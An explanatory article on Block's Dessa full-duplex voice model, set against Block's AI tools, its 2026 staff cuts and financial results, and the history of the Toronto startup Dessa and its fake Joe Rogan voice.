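# Why the payments company Block built its own voice model, Dessa

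## What is Block, and what did it announce in October 2026?

Block, Inc. is an American financial technology company that runs Square, a payments and sales system for shops and restaurants, and Cash App, a money app for consumers. On 23 October 2026 it showed Dessa, an AI model that holds spoken conversations and that Block says it trained only on recorded human speech, not text. The company published recordings of people talking to Dessa and invited a few researchers to try it, but did not connect the model to any of its payment products.

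### Square, Cash App and the rest of Block

Block started as Square, and its oldest business is the card reader or tablet on a shop counter. Merchants pay a fee on each card payment they take through Square, which also sells them hardware, software for running the business, and loans. Consumers use Block's other main product, Cash App, to send each other money, spend with a debit card, borrow small sums and buy bitcoin, and Block earns fees from these services. At its investor day, Block (2025) said that in 2015 it had one core market, payments in the United States, and that over the next five years it took Square abroad and built up Cash App. The parent company changed its name from Square to Block in 2021 (Caffier, 2026).

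Block also has several smaller brands besides its two large ones. Afterpay lets shoppers pay in instalments; Block completed the purchase in 2022 for a reported $13.9 billion in stock, according to AI Engineer's *Your AI Agent Isn't an Engineer*. Tidal streams music, and Proto makes bitcoin-mining equipment. XYZ, the company behind the .xyz web addresses that Block favours, also lists Spiral, Buzz and Berd among Block's properties. Spiral works on bitcoin software. Buzz is a workspace that people share with AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks), and Berd is a desktop app for such agents.

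Block judges its growth by gross profit, which is revenue less the direct cost of earning it. Revenue would be misleading because of bitcoin. When a Cash App customer buys $100 of bitcoin, Block counts roughly all $100 as revenue, though it spends nearly all of it on buying the coin. In the third quarter of 2026, the bitcoin businesses brought in $1.804 billion of revenue but only $52 million of gross profit, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese report drawn from Block's letter to shareholders. Bitcoin therefore made up about 27% of the quarter's revenue, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) gives as $6.72 billion, but less than 2% of its $3.24 billion gross profit. Cash App, with 60 million accounts active in September, contributed $2.07 billion of that gross profit, and Square contributed $1.16 billion, nearly all of the rest.

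Lending drives much of the growth. Block lends through Square Loans, Afterpay and Cash App Borrow, which it described in a shareholder letter (Block, 2024), although it describes Square and Cash App as financial services platforms, not banks (Block, 2025). Consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables grew faster, by 65.6% to $601.7 million, according to 品傳媒, citing Reuters. Block still raised its full-year profit forecast, which Shaju and Srivastava (2026) attributed to Cash App and steady consumer spending in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*.

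Block had not yet earned any revenue directly from AI when it showed Dessa. Owen Jennings, who leads its business side, said in early November that the fourth quarter would be the first in which Block earned revenue directly from AI tools, 品傳媒 reported. But Block (2026) had already told shareholders in its first-quarter letter that AI had become "more central to how Block operates" and to what it builds for customers.

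Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter and once ran it, is also Block's co-founder and chairman. He leads Block under the title "Block Head" instead of chief executive. The small lab that made Dessa reports directly to him, according to Block's announcement page, *Dessa*. A speech team inside Square or Cash App would presumably report to someone responsible for releasing a product.

### One sentence, two kinds of voice system

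Most AI products are built on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and can then adapt to many uses. The familiar ones learned mostly from text. Developers commonly make them conversational by voice with a cascade, a system that turns the user's speech into text, has a language model answer in text, and reads the answer aloud.

Block offers a good test sentence on its page: "I didn't say she stole my CUDA code." (CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips.) A caller who stresses "she" means that somebody else took the code. Stressing "stole" implies that she only borrowed it, and stressing "my" implies that the code belonged to another person.

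In a cascade, the sentence first reaches a speech recogniser. Once the system judges that the caller has finished, usually from a short silence, the recogniser produces a transcript. The transcript holds the same eight words whichever one the caller stressed, and it also leaves out a laugh or a cracking voice. Next, a language model composes a reply from the transcript. Earlier parts of the conversation may make the intended meaning plain. If they don't, the model can only use the most likely reading, and it may well answer a point the caller never made. Last, a speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound, with an intonation that suits the written words but no information about how the caller sounded. Developers can recover some of the lost information by having the recogniser add labels such as "laughing" or "upset" to the transcript, but these describe the voice only coarsely.

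The cascade also adds delay, because each stage waits for the one before it. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the result as robotic conversation with unnatural pauses. Cutting the silence threshold shortens the wait, but the system then interrupts any caller who stops mid-sentence to think.

A cascade still preserves all the words as text in the middle of the system, where a developer can log them, check the reply before anyone hears it, or look something up in a database. The developer can also replace the language model with a better one without changing the rest of the system. According to The Decoder, cascades also let developers choose the voice and the role it plays. These advantages matter to a business that is responsible for what its phone line tells people, and they partly explain why cascades have lasted.

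A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly. It receives the caller's sentence as a series of short slices of sound, which preserve the stress on "she" as a syllable slightly louder, longer or higher than those around it. The model can respond to that stress only if it has learned in training that such differences change what a sentence means. Its spoken reply can also include a softer tone or a laugh.

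The main loss is control. Unless the developer adds a text channel, there is no transcript to inspect before the caller hears the answer, and the model is harder to steer. *PersonaPlex* (2026), a paper on a speech-to-speech model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, says that earlier models of this type had one fixed voice and one fixed role, which made them awkward for structured work such as customer service. NVIDIA's model lets the user control the role with a written prompt and the voice with a sample of speech.

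Some speech-to-speech models, which work directly in sound, still wait for the speaker to finish before replying. A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, as people can on a phone call. It continuously receives the caller's audio and produces its own, though its output may be silence for long stretches. While the caller is still saying "stole", the model can say "mm-hm". This kind of short sound, which shows the listener is following, is called a backchannel. The model can also stop mid-answer if the caller adds "no, wait".

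Dessa is not the first model of this kind. NVIDIA says that Moshi, a model from the French lab Kyutai, introduced full-duplex conversation, and PersonaPlex had it months before Block's announcement. Block complains that current voice AI turns speech into text and discards the rest, which is true of cascaded systems but not of Moshi or PersonaPlex.

### What Block said on 23 October

Dorsey announced the model on X (formerly Twitter) as "the most authentic full-duplex speech model ever built" (quoted in Croucher, 2026, *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*). Authenticity in speech has no agreed measure, and Block published no test results alongside the claim.

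Block says that it used "nothing but human conversation" to train Dessa. This rules out all written text, including transcripts of the recordings as well as books and web pages. It also rules out starting with a model that had already been trained, so Block could not have used the popular shortcut of teaching a text-trained language model to handle sound. If both claims are true, every word Dessa uses and every fact it repeats came from people talking. By contrast, NVIDIA trained PersonaPlex on a large set of synthetic conversations, which text-based language models wrote and speech synthesisers voiced.

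Block says that, "as far as we know", Dessa is the first AI trained only on human speech that can hold a realistic live conversation with a person. The claim allows for earlier models that learned from sound alone but could not hold a live conversation, and for earlier full-duplex models that relied on text. Croucher likewise says that lifelike AI voices are not new and that Dessa differs in how it learned. Outsiders cannot yet confirm the claim, because Block has not described the recordings or how it processed them.

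Block says Dessa learned language from hundreds of times fewer words than large language models use. (The figure of "thousands" in The News International's *Block's Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026) is a mistake. Block uses "thousands" to compare the bytes a word takes up in speech and in writing.) Block also says it trained the model on a single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked AI processors, which is modest equipment beside the data centres of the large AI companies. But Block did not say how long the training ran, so the hardware is little guide to the total computing used. A year on one cabinet is about fifty times as much computing as a week.

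Block says that Dessa runs "faster than real time", meaning that it takes less than a second to produce a second of speech. Any model must be at least this fast to keep up a live conversation. What a caller notices is the delay before a reply begins, which is a separate measure. Block gave no figure for that delay, promising only "no awkward wait".

Block also says that Dessa runs locally on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip, or on better hardware. Running locally means that the laptop does the computing, so a conversation need not be sent to a company's servers. It also roughly limits the model's size, because the model has to fit in the laptop's memory. EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports Block as saying that Dessa runs faster than real time on the MacBook. Block made the speed claim and the MacBook claim in neighbouring sentences and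 may have meant this, since a local model that lagged would be of little use for talking, but it did not say so.

Block gives curiosity, better understanding between people and AI, and safety as its reasons for making Dessa. The announcement mentions Block's payments products, Square and Cash App, only in the privacy notice at the foot of the page, which lists them among the products it does not cover. Block calls Dessa a "Conversation Model" rather than a foundation model, and it leaves open how well a model of this kind picks up facts or a new language. There is no good evidence that Dessa would serve as a foundation for anything else until somebody adapts it to a second task.

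### What Block released, and to whom

Block calls Dessa a research preview, meaning an early showing of a model that is not yet a product, with limited or no access. Block released recordings, but not the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it), a programming interface that would let other companies' software use it, or a product that includes Dessa. Its page gives no release date and, as EconoTimes points out, no model size, amount of training data or evaluation results. All the demonstrations came from Block, and Croucher calls them hand-picked. Owners of a suitable MacBook therefore cannot check the claim about the MacBook.

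Block offered the model itself only to AI safety researchers, whom it wants to look for risks that its own team has not foreseen. It is unclear whether any of them had access by the day after the announcement. Caffier wrote that the team had "already granted" early access to a small group, and EconoTimes also reported that access had opened. Block itself wrote "We're giving" a small group early access and asked interested researchers to get in touch. This could mean that the group was already at work and had room for more, or that Block had yet to assemble it. The news reports seem to paraphrase this passage, since neither names a researcher who had used the model, so Block's wording is the safer guide.

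Press coverage up to early December 2026 has not mentioned downloadable weights, a technical report or wider access, though a research paper could have appeared without the press noticing. In *Twitter founder's new talking bot nails human speech*, published on 4 November, Laidlaw (2026) describes what people do in the demos, praising the voice but finding the conversation rather dim. Two weeks later, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) covered Block's results after a restructuring that cut more than 40% of its staff, and mentioned Dessa only as a model the company had unveiled in late October.

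## How does Dessa fit Dorsey's AI strategy and the 2026 restructuring?

Block had been building AI tools for nearly three years when it showed Dessa, but these were mostly software built around other companies' models. Its programmers began in early 2024 with goose, an agent for their own use. In February 2026 Dorsey cut more than 40% of Block's staff, arguing that such tools let a smaller team do more. Block then offered its tools to other businesses, with Buzz in July and Builderlab in November.

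### goose, an agent that runs on other companies' models

Block's engineers built the AI agent goose to help them write software, then found that it could also do other office tasks, such as organising calendars and sending emails. Schwartz (2025) reported this in *Block launches open-source AI agent Goose*, based on an interview with Manik Surtani, who leads Block's open-source work. Block released goose as open-source software on 28 January 2025, so anyone can read, use and change the code.

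Software like goose, which programmers call a harness, lets a language model act as well as answer. Suppose a programmer asks goose to find out why a test keeps failing. It sends the request to a language model, along with a list of tools the model may use, such as reading a file or running a command. The model requests the test file, and goose sends back the contents. The model may then request a change to one line and another run of the test. This continues until the test passes or the model stops without a fix. The model makes all the difficult judgements, while goose supplies the tools and the permission to use them.

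Block does not supply the model that goose runs on. At launch, Schwartz wrote, users could connect goose to OpenAI's o1 or to R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Block built goose around the Model Context Protocol, according to Fortune (2026). This shared standard links AI models to outside software and data, so a developer who has connected a calendar can keep the connection when a better model comes along. Block gains whenever another company improves its models, but it cannot control how those models behave or what they cost.

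Dorsey posted "Open source everything" on X the day before the release. Surtani told Schwartz that openness matters even more for a financial company, because customers want transparency. But Schwartz noted that open-source tools are rare in the financial industry, often because of worries about security and privacy. In December 2025, Block joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

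In the shareholder letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 7 May, Block calls goose the first harness to let foundation models carry out work across an enterprise. Outsiders would struggle to check that, since a company can use such a tool for a long time without telling anyone. But Block began work on goose in early 2024, two years before the big job cut, so Dorsey did not invent an interest in AI to explain the cut.

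### The February 2026 restructuring

On 26 February 2026 Dorsey told staff in a letter, which he also posted publicly as @jack, that Block would shrink by nearly half, from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. More than 4,000 people would either leave or enter consultation, the formal talks some countries require before layoffs. Those leaving would get 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, six months of health care and $5,000, with similar terms outside the United States.

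Dorsey wrote that Block was not in trouble, and that its gross profit was growing and its profitability improving. But he said AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams" had made a new way of working possible, and that this was speeding up. He considered cutting gradually over months or years, but chose to act at once because repeated rounds of cuts damage morale, focus and trust. He also said of the decisions about which people and roles to keep that "we may have gotten some of them wrong".

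Dorsey expected Block to shrink to this size eventually and made the cuts early. He did not claim that AI had already taken over the work of 4,000 people. His argument is harder to test because it rests partly on tools that Block had yet to build or improve when the staff left.

Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator the same day, estimated the cost at $450 million to $500 million. Most of it was cash for notice periods, severance and benefits, and the rest came from employees' share awards. 商傳媒, citing the Observer, later put the cost at about $495 million, or roughly $120,000 for each person who left. Block expected to book most of the cost in the first quarter, and it reported an operating loss of $172 million for that quarter. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out costs such as severance, still reached a record $728 million.

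Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios, in *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026), called the reaction a standing ovation that gave other chief executives permission, or even an incentive, to consider similar cuts. Dorsey predicted that most companies would make them within a year, according to Angelo (2026), in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*. The jump in the share price is no evidence that Dorsey was right about AI, because investors would have welcomed lower costs whatever had made them possible.

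The layoffs included people who were building Block's AI tools. Fortune interviewed one of them, O'Brien, who had joined the goose team only weeks earlier after losing a job at Microsoft. Her team had been building automations quickly, including tools that wrote release notes and made videos in minutes, and a way to order food through ChatGPT and pay through Block's systems. O'Brien did not blame Dorsey or her managers. She described the cut as a "light switch" decision about risk and survival that other companies might soon face, and said she no longer considered technology jobs secure. She was one of more than 4,000 people laid off, and her account does not settle why Block cut so deeply.

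### Buzz and Builderlab

On 21 July, five months after the cut, Block released Buzz, the workspace that people share with agents. Only the person using an ordinary chatbot sees the exchange, but in Buzz the whole team can follow the agents' work in shared spaces. Each agent has a name, an avatar and a personality, and people can tag it as they would a colleague. They can also check afterwards what it did, according to Faye (2026) in *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026*.

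The idea follows from Dorsey's argument, reported by SiliconANGLE, that organisations should use AI to change how they coordinate instead of adding it to existing jobs as a productivity aid. Bradley Axen, Block's head of AI capabilities, said at the launch that every company would need a place where people and agents work together, and that the open question was whether it would be proprietary.

Buzz was unfinished when Block launched it as version 0.4.22. It had apps for Mac, Windows and Linux but not yet for phones, and Block had not finished the approval gates, which make an agent stop and wait for a person's consent. A team that uses agents to draft documents can manage without these gates, but a company would probably want them before letting agents send refunds or change prices. Block released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets other companies build it into their own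 products. It gave no price for the version it planned to host and no figures for use outside Block.

Builderlab, a set of tools for teams and agents, followed in November. It is built on Buzz and aimed at other businesses. Faye describes agents that developers can customise with plug-ins, and security controls meant to let a company trust agents that work unsupervised, for example overnight. Faye also calls the design model-agnostic, meaning it does not depend on any one company's AI model. As with goose, Block provides the software in which the agents work, and customers can use a model from another company.

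At the launch in San Francisco, Dorsey said Block had built the tools because it needed them and had opened them because the business opportunity was far larger than Block, 商傳媒 reported. Paul Gillin of SiliconANGLE explained in Faye's article that Block is following a common open-source business model, giving the software away and charging for the convenience of a hosted version. A customer with good engineers can run the software without paying Block, so the hosted version has to be worth the money. Gillin also thought Builderlab could threaten subscription software companies, because workers would spend less time switching between applications. But he said Block had told the audience little about how it would turn the product into a business.

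Builderlab gives Dorsey a commercial reason to credit AI for Block's results, because his own company is the best example he can show a buyer. Dorsey said in August that other businesses could repeat what Block had done, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). He may well believe it, and he argued for AI in February, before Builderlab was on sale. But a customer considering Builderlab should look for evidence beyond Dorsey's word.

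### Did AI make the cut possible, or had Block overhired?

Block's May letter contains the best evidence for Dorsey's account. Block wrote that by mid-April, each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to the code that runs its live products as in January. It also reported that the rate at which code changes caused problems was down more than 70% in the first quarter from a year earlier, and more than 40% from the previous quarter.

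Code changes per engineer rose to 2.5 times their earlier level, but the number of engineers was falling at the same time. If Block cut engineers in line with the rest of the company, it kept about six out of every ten, and each of them would have made about 1.7 times as many changes even if Block's total output had stayed flat. A rise to 2.5 times implies that the total grew by about half. Unless Block lost at least 60% of its engineers, considerably more than its overall cut, it was producing more code changes with fewer people.

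However, more code changes do not necessarily mean more useful software. An engineer can deliver the same feature as one large change or ten small ones, and an agent can produce small changes very easily. Block also chose January as the starting point and published only the ratio.

Dorsey announced the cut eight weeks into a thirteen-week quarter, so much of the quarter's improvement in incident rates came while the old workforce was still there. Block attributes the improvement to "a combination" of AI and a broader focus on reliability. Its report that incident rates kept improving in the two months after the cut is more telling, and is good evidence against the fear that losing 4,000 people would quickly break its systems.

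Block also says its internal agent, Builderbot, does work people used to do. Builderbot checks proposed changes against a broader view of Block's systems, because a change that looks safe in one place can cause trouble in another. In early April, Builderbot or another AI tool reviewed more than nine in ten proposed changes to production code. Builderbot was also making 15% of those changes almost by itself, with a person only approving the release. This reduced the work people had to do, though they were still more involved in the other 85%. By August, Dorsey was claiming more broadly that AI was helping Block develop and ship products faster even after it had cut nearly half its staff, Adams reported. Payments Dive wrote the same month that Block had fully embraced open-source AI tools for coding and other internal tasks. Both statements are harder to check than the April figures.

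The rival explanation is that Block had hired too many people and needed to cut costs. The strongest evidence for it is what Dorsey said before goose existed. In late 2023 he told staff that the company's growth had "far outpaced" that of its business and revenue, according to Fortune (2024). Block laid off about 1,000 employees in early 2024 and then put a strict cap on hiring, as Fortune (2024) reported that July. Dorsey reorganised the company at the same time, replacing separate business units with company-wide departments for engineering, design, product and sales. He said he wanted to fix problems of "collaboration, craft and flexibility".

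Block was also under pressure from a poor share price. In November 2024 the stock was about 70% below its 2021 high and flat for the year, while the Nasdaq had risen nearly 22%. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) traced the restructuring back to 2024 and the weak share price, and noted earlier, smaller job cuts that Block had often tied to annual performance. On 7 February 2026, less than three weeks before Dorsey's letter, Fortune (2026) reported layoffs of 10% as part of an efficiency push.

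Block's regulatory notice is weak evidence about AI's role in the job cuts. The company said it was cutting jobs to match its structure to its "operating model and strategic priorities", and that passage doesn't mention AI. But lawyers write such notices in general terms, and Block attached a shareholder letter in which Dorsey named AI as the reason. Block (2026), the company's first-quarter report to the regulator, is also weak evidence. It lists the benefits of AI and of the job cut among the company's expectations, but companies routinely include such lists to protect themselves if a forecast turns out wrong.

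Both explanations are probably partly right. Overhiring explains why Block started cutting in 2024, when its agents could do little, and why it could lose so many people without an obvious collapse, but it does not easily explain why the remaining engineers made so many more code changes. AI may also have persuaded Dorsey to cut much more than another 10%. How many of the 4,000 job cuts resulted from each cause is unknown. Block could help answer this by publishing how many people it cut from each department, or by comparing teams that received the tools early with similar teams that received them late.

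### What the 2026 results can and cannot settle

Block's profits rose sharply after the cut, and Dorsey's supporters can reasonably say that the disaster some people feared did not happen. The table compares the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after Block expected to have substantially finished the restructuring. For 2025, the gross profit figure comes from Digital Transactions and the adjusted operating income figure from Shaju and Srivastava. The 2025 figures for development spending and losses are calculated from the 11% fall in spending that 商傳媒 reported and the 65.6% rise in losses that Block reported.

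| Measure | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $2.66 billion | $3.24 billion | up 22% |
| Adjusted operating income | $480 million | $923 million | up 92% |
| Product development spending | about $715 million | $636 million | down 11% |
| Losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables | about $363 million | $602 million | up 66% |

Block's 92% rise in profit appears to have come mostly from higher gross profit, rather than from AI reducing development spending, which fell 11%. Gross profit rose by about $580 million, more than the $443 million rise in adjusted operating income. Block counts losses on loans and payments as an operating cost, and higher losses offset about $240 million of the gain. That leaves about $100 million, less than a quarter of the improvement, to be explained by lower spending elsewhere. The fall of about $80 million in development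 spending would cover most of that. This calculation is rough because adjusted income leaves out some costs that the reported spending figures include.

It may also undervalue the restructuring. A company whose gross profit grows by 22% would normally spend more on staff. If Block's costs would otherwise have risen by several hundred million dollars, the restructuring saved that amount too. Nobody can observe what Block would have spent with 10,000 employees, which is one reason the results cannot isolate the effect of AI.

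Lending is a better explanation. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the jump in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business. Besides the 40% growth in consumer loans, the volume of Afterpay Post-Purchase, which lets customers split a payment into instalments after a purchase, more than tripled. Block may have used AI to build its loan products faster or to choose borrowers better. But it had also opened its loans to more customers and was lending more to each active borrower, as it said in its May letter, and a lender can raise gross profit in these ways regardless of how many programmers it employs.

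Loans also bring in income before all the losses have appeared. If some of this year's borrowers fail to repay, part of the profit will prove temporary, and AI will have had little to do with its rise or fall. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, told Shaju and Srivastava that repayment on Cash App Borrow remained strong. But losses were growing about three times as fast as gross profit.

Block was also growing before the cut. Gross profit rose 18% in the third quarter of 2025, with Cash App up 24%, according to Digital Transactions. It rose 27% in the first quarter of 2026, when the old workforce was still in place for most of the quarter. On these figures, growth did not speed up after the cut. The slowdown to 22% does not mean that the cut did harm, though, because growth rates depend partly on how good the same quarter was a year earlier.

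Development spending is a more direct measure of what happened to the workforce. It fell only 11%, even though Block cut more than 40% of its staff. The cuts may have fallen more heavily on support, sales and administration. Block may also be paying more to the engineers it kept, or spending some of the savings on AI models and computing. 商傳媒 takes the fall in spending, alongside the rise in gross profit, as a sign that AI and automation are making up for the lost staff. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if the departed staff had been contributing little to growth.

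Before the restructuring, Block forecast nearly $12 billion of gross profit and $2.7 billion of adjusted operating profit for 2026, according to a summary published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. By November it was forecasting $12.63 billion and $3.52 billion, 品傳媒 reported. The forecast for adjusted operating profit had risen by about 30%, but the forecast for gross profit by only about 5%. Block had hoped to reach $4.6 billion of adjusted operating profit in 2028, and it now expects almost exactly that in 2027.

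This is the most favourable view of the restructuring, since it compares Block with its own plan and not with a weaker year. Block's planned costs, calculated as expected gross profit minus expected profit, fell from about $9.3 billion to $9.1 billion, even though the company did more business and was still paying the old salaries in the first months of the year. If the growth in lending also brought larger losses than Block had planned for, it must have saved more than $200 million elsewhere. The comparison is good evidence that the smaller company costs less to run, but it doesn't show whether Block could have run it just as cheaply without AI.

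The adjusted figures also make the year look somewhat better than it was. In the third quarter, Block took about $435 million of charges, mostly for legal matters, which it excludes from adjusted operating income. A rise of about $230 million in the value of its bitcoin partly offset those charges in its reported earnings. These items are unrelated to AI, but they are large compared with the savings that people are trying to detect.

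Block forecasts gross profit of $14.52 billion for 2027, up 15%. That would be slower growth than in 2026, though from a larger base. Shaju and Srivastava report that the company expects its AI investments to drive sustained growth.

### What sets Dessa apart from the earlier tools

So far AI has helped Block mainly by doing work inside the company. Owen Jennings said the fourth quarter would bring the first revenue directly from AI tools, a change that would show what customers will pay for them. In August, Payments Dive reported, Dorsey told analysts that the company was still gathering customers' views and could experiment with several pricing models before choosing one. Block was considering how to charge for new tools as well as those already in Cash App and Square. Neither Shaju and Srivastava nor 24/7 Wall St. gives an amount for the fourth quarter, and the first revenue could be very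 small. Block published its last fourth-quarter results in late February, so the figure should appear in early 2027 if Block reports it separately.

None of that revenue is likely to come from Dessa, which is still a research preview. Dessa also does not fit Dorsey's argument for the restructuring, which was that AI tools would let fewer people build and run the company. goose and Builderbot do this fairly directly by writing and checking code, and Buzz is meant to do it by having agents work alongside people. Block has presented Dessa as a model for conversation and has not said that it saves Block's staff any work.

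The larger difference is that Block built Dessa itself. With goose, Block left the hardest part, the model, to companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and it kept Builderlab independent of any one supplier. That approach is cautious, because Block does not have to pay for training and can switch models as soon as a better one appears. Block trained Dessa without even a text-trained model to start from. If rivals improve their voice models next year, Block will have to improve Dessa or fall behind.

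Dessa is also an exception to Dorsey's rule about openness. Block published the code for goose and Buzz, and outsiders could use both on the day of release. It has not released Dessa's weights, although Dessa is the only model in this line of work that Block could open without anyone else's permission. Safety may be the reason, since a convincing human voice is easier to misuse than a coding agent's calendar plug-in, and Block may still release the weights.

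How much Block spent on Dessa is unknown. The company was spending less on product development in the quarter before it showed the model, and a small lab with one cabinet of processors need not have cost much for a company that spends $636 million a quarter on development. That could help explain how the project survived a year of cuts, especially since the lab reported to Dorsey, who was making them. In his February letter, Dorsey promised to build the company "with intelligence at the core of everything we do". Dessa fits that promise, but so would almost any AI project, and Block has not said that the restructuring and the voice model are part of a single plan.

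## Who built Dessa, and why did Block already have a speech team?

Block already had a speech team because it had bought one six years earlier, largely for other reasons. In February 2020, Block, then called Square, acquired Dessa, a Toronto startup that had built machine-learning software for banks and become famous for a fake recording of the podcaster Joe Rogan. Two of the three engineers who made that recording are now in the lab that built the 2026 voice model, which is named after the startup.

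### A startup that began with banks

Stephen Piron, Eric Kin-Ho Lee, Vince Wong and Ragavan Thurairatnam founded Dessa in 2016 as DeepLearni.ng. At the time of the sale, Piron and Lee were joint chief executives, Wong ran operations and Thurairatnam led machine learning, according to BetaKit's *Toronto machine learning startup Dessa acquired by Square*. The company raised $9 million in September 2017 and was a founding partner of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto.

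Dessa's early customers included large banks. VentureBeat reported that it worked with Scotiabank on a system that analysed credit card customers' behaviour to improve collections. A lender uses such a system to decide, for example, which late payers need a reminder and which are unlikely to pay at all. So before Dessa was known for speech, it had worked on a problem that Square also faced as a lender.

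Speech was one of several interests at Dessa, a company of just over 30 people. By 2020 it was also selling tools to other developers. Atlas let them run and compare thousands of AI experiments, and Orbit monitored models already in use and warned of failures or odd data. Dessa's engineers had also built a program that finds supernovas.

### RealTalk, the fake Joe Rogan

In May 2019 Dessa published a fake recording of Joe Rogan announcing a hockey team made up of chimpanzees and wondering whether life is a simulation. Three Dessa engineers, Hashiam Kadhim, Joe Palermo and Rayhane Mama, had made the voice with a system called RealTalk. *Aping Joe Rogan*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as their independent project. Other people had already faked voices, but Axios (2019) wrote that the quality was new.

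Press reports from the time only outline how RealTalk worked. The engineers trained it on recordings of Rogan so that it could speak typed sentences in his voice. Vice's *This AI-Generated Joe Rogan Voice Sounds So Real It's Scary* quotes a Dessa spokesperson as saying that the recording came from "a text only input". That rules out an easier method, in which an actor performs the lines and software changes only the sound of the voice.

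The engineers wrote that the same approach could copy anyone's voice, given enough data, but they did not tell reporters how much was enough. Gizmodo pointed out that Rogan had released 1,299 episodes, most of them two to three hours long, so Dessa could have drawn on thousands of hours. It may have used far less, since Vice mentioned a similar imitation of the psychologist Jordan Peterson that needed at least six hours.

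Dessa withheld the model, code and training data because it feared misuse, but promised a technical overview within days. Its engineers listed scam calls, harassment and the impersonation of politicians among the dangers, and better translation and accessibility tools among the benefits.

Dessa did publish a quiz that asked people to tell the real Rogan from the fake. Vice's reporter got seven out of eight right, while Gizmodo's, who had heard a lot of Rogan over the years, failed. Two journalists are a tiny sample, but both noticed flaws in the voice. Vice's reporter heard slight differences in inflection, and Gizmodo's thought the fake sounded a little stilted, like Rogan reading an advertisement. *Aping Joe Rogan* also found that the rhythm and intonation gave the fake away.

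Those weaknesses are expected in a system that works from typed words, because text gives little guidance on how to say them. Block now presents Dessa as the solution to this problem. However, RealTalk read a script in a known person's voice, whereas Dessa generates its own words and speaks in its own voice. RealTalk is good evidence that the team could already make convincing speech in 2019, but not that it knew how to make a machine converse.

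### The detector, and an argument about releasing it

Four months later Dessa released free, open-source software for detecting fake audio. Thurairatnam said the company felt a responsibility to release an antidote after making the Rogan voice, according to Axios' *Revenge of the deepfake detectives* (2019). He expected criminals to move much faster than the people trying to stop them, and called the detector a starting point. Dessa also stood to gain, because users had to download one of its free platforms before they could run the detector.

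Google, Facebook and others were publishing collections of fake videos that month so that researchers could train their own detectors. Dessa instead published a finished detector, which carries an extra risk. A forger can run a fake clip through the detector, adjust the system that made the clip and try again until one passes, and can automate the whole process.

Thurairatnam accepted that a determined person could do this, but thought that the chance of better detectors outweighed the danger. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the State University of New York at Albany, was less sure, telling Axios that such code would help both sides, "but probably more for making better generators". Lyu's worry is reasonable, since a detector is most useful when forgers cannot practise against it. But a secret detector protects only the few organisations that have it, and only they can improve it. Axios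 gave no accuracy figures for Dessa's detector, so it is unclear how much protection it offered.

Fake voices already mattered to companies that move money. Axios mentioned that someone had recently used a fake voice to cheat a chief executive out of $240,000, and in 2026 Croucher called convincing AI voices "an incredible gift to scammers".

### What Square wanted from the purchase

Square (2020) announced the deal on 7 February 2020 without giving a price. It said Dessa's engineers would strengthen its machine learning, which could improve its products in areas such as customer engagement and risk management. Risk management at a payments company includes spotting stolen cards and judging who will repay a loan, and Dessa had done similar work for Scotiabank.

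Square also gave one of the statement's five paragraphs to deepfakes. It described fake audio and video as a growing fraud threat to businesses of all kinds, and called it "both timely and smart" to have a team with deepfake experience. VentureBeat reported that Piron expected at least part of Dessa's work at Square to involve protecting financial tools from deepfakes.

Piron wrote in a blog post that Dessa had wanted to use AI to improve financial services. He said its work for big banks had "made an impact, but we knew it had its limits". He admired Square for serving people traditional banks might leave behind. He wrote that Dessa had not planned to sell itself and that the two companies met "in a serendipitous way".

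Neither Square nor Dessa mentioned building a voice that customers could talk to. Square may have had such a plan, since it had bought Eloquent Labs, a San Francisco conversational AI business, in 2019. But the stated reasons for the Dessa deal suggest that Square wanted a general machine-learning team that could also detect fakes. If so, Square had little need for the team's ability to generate speech.

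Square let Dessa keep its name, founders and Toronto office, and promised no immediate changes to Dessa's products or customers. Dorsey was already running Square when it bought Dessa, so his connection with the team goes back at least that far.

### Inside Block, from 2020 to 2026

By June 2021, several of the team were publishing research as Cash App Labs. In *NWT*, Mama, Tyndel and colleagues (2021) described a system that generates a video of someone speaking from a recording of their voice. They trained it on 33.4 hours of *Last Week Tonight*, the comedian John Oliver's television show.

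The system had two parts, which the team trained separately. The first learned to compress each video frame, 256 by 224 pixels, into a grid of 16 by 14 codes, and to rebuild the picture from those codes. The second predicted the codes step by step from the sound of Oliver's voice, much as a language model predicts pieces of words. The first part then turned the predicted codes into pictures. The system generated Oliver's gestures from the audio and didn't need a transcript.

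Viewers gave the best version 3.96 for how natural the face looked and 3.88 for how well the lips matched the sound. Real footage scored about 4.8 on both, and an earlier system, Wav2Lip, scored 2.06 for lip matching. But viewers rated the overall naturalness of the team's videos at just 2.84, so few people would have mistaken them for the real show.

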